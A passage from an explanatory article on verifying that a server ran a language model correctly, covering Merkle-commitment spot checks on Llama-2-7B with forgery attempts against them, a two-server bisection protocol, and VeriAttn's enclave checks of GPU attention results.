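2. The server runs the model, builds another Merkle tree over all the internal values, and sends the client the root hash with the answer. It can't change the values after this.
3. The client makes a random choice that determines a path through the network, from one output back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
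4. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals the neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The client checks these against the two root hashes and repeats the arithmetic.

Suppose a neuron receives the values 2 and 3 through weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Its result should be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 before the layer applies any further function. If the server committed to 0.9, the client rejects the answer.

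On Llama-2-7B, committing to the internal values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took 12.4 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 KB for zkLLM. The 3.4 MB proof also reveals some of the weights, which a company with a private model might not accept.

Anchuri and colleagues first tested whether the method could distinguish the chat version of Llama-2-7B from its base model. It could, because the two models' internal values differed measurably in every part of the network. The researchers then tried to forge values that would pass. One attack used optimization to search for internal values that fit the model's output. The average mismatch along a path never fell below 0.373, while a perfect forgery would have a mismatch of zero.

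Their swap attack came much closer. They exchanged the scores of the most and least likely tokens, then searched for internal values that would produce the altered scores. The smallest mismatch was 0.031. The client would reject this forgery if its rounding tolerance were below 0.031, but a higher tolerance could let it through.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that these failed attacks don't prove the method is secure. If an attacker changes a single neuron in a layer of *N*, one random path has at most a 1/*N* chance of including it. With 4,096 neurons, that is about 0.02%. Even 1,000 independent paths would include it only about 22% of the time, and the proofs could add up to more than 3 GB. An attacker who adds 3 to the score for "deny" changes one of tens of thousands of output values. For now, the method is much better at detecting a substituted model than a small, deliberate change,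 and Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

They also describe a method for a client who can ask two servers and knows that at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the servers compare their internal values halfway through the computation, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on. A computation with a billion values takes about 30 rounds, after which the client checks a single neuron to see which server is wrong. This works only if honest servers round identically, so they would have to match the settings Cankaya lists.

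### An enclave that checks the GPU

Another design keeps an enclave but uses it to check the results of an ordinary, untrusted GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to attention, the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. In the paper's system, VeriAttn, the GPU does most of the work and the enclave checks the results before using them.

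The enclave can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If the GPU reports that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the enclave picks a secret random vector *w* and tests whether

*A*(*B w*) = *C w*

This needs far less arithmetic because each step multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers. Suppose the correct *C* has rows (4, 2) and (10, 4), and *w* is (1, 3). Then *C w* is (10, 22). If the GPU changes the final 4 to a 5, the second number becomes 25, and the enclave detects the error.

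Attention also uses exponentials, which this test can't check. To check them, the enclave uses the fact that the logarithm of *eᵃ* × *eᵇ* is *a* + *b*. It raises each of the GPU's results to a secret power, multiplies them together, and compares the logarithm of the product with the sum of the original exponents, each multiplied by its secret power.

Rounding also limits how small a change this method can detect. Chen and colleagues measured the discrepancies in honest runs and set the tolerance at twice the largest one. They ran four checks on Qwen3-14B, each with 1,000 corrupted results and 1,000 clean ones. The enclave detected every corruption and raised no false alarms. The checks were 11 to 20 times as fast as recomputing the results. However, each corrupted value differed from the correct one by at least 0.01, so the test doesn't show how well VeriAttn would detect smaller changes.

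With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as a model running entirely inside the enclave. Chen and colleagues don't compare it with an unprotected GPU, so it is unclear how much the protection slows inference overall.

VeriAttn can stop a bad result before it reaches the user, which an audit normally can't. It should detect Rowhammer damage or altered GPU code that noticeably changes the attention results. The other layers need similar checks, and Chen and colleagues suggest existing methods for those. The enclave's own software has to prepare the input and choose the tokens correctly, so the customer still depends on attestation, which TEE.fail can defeat.
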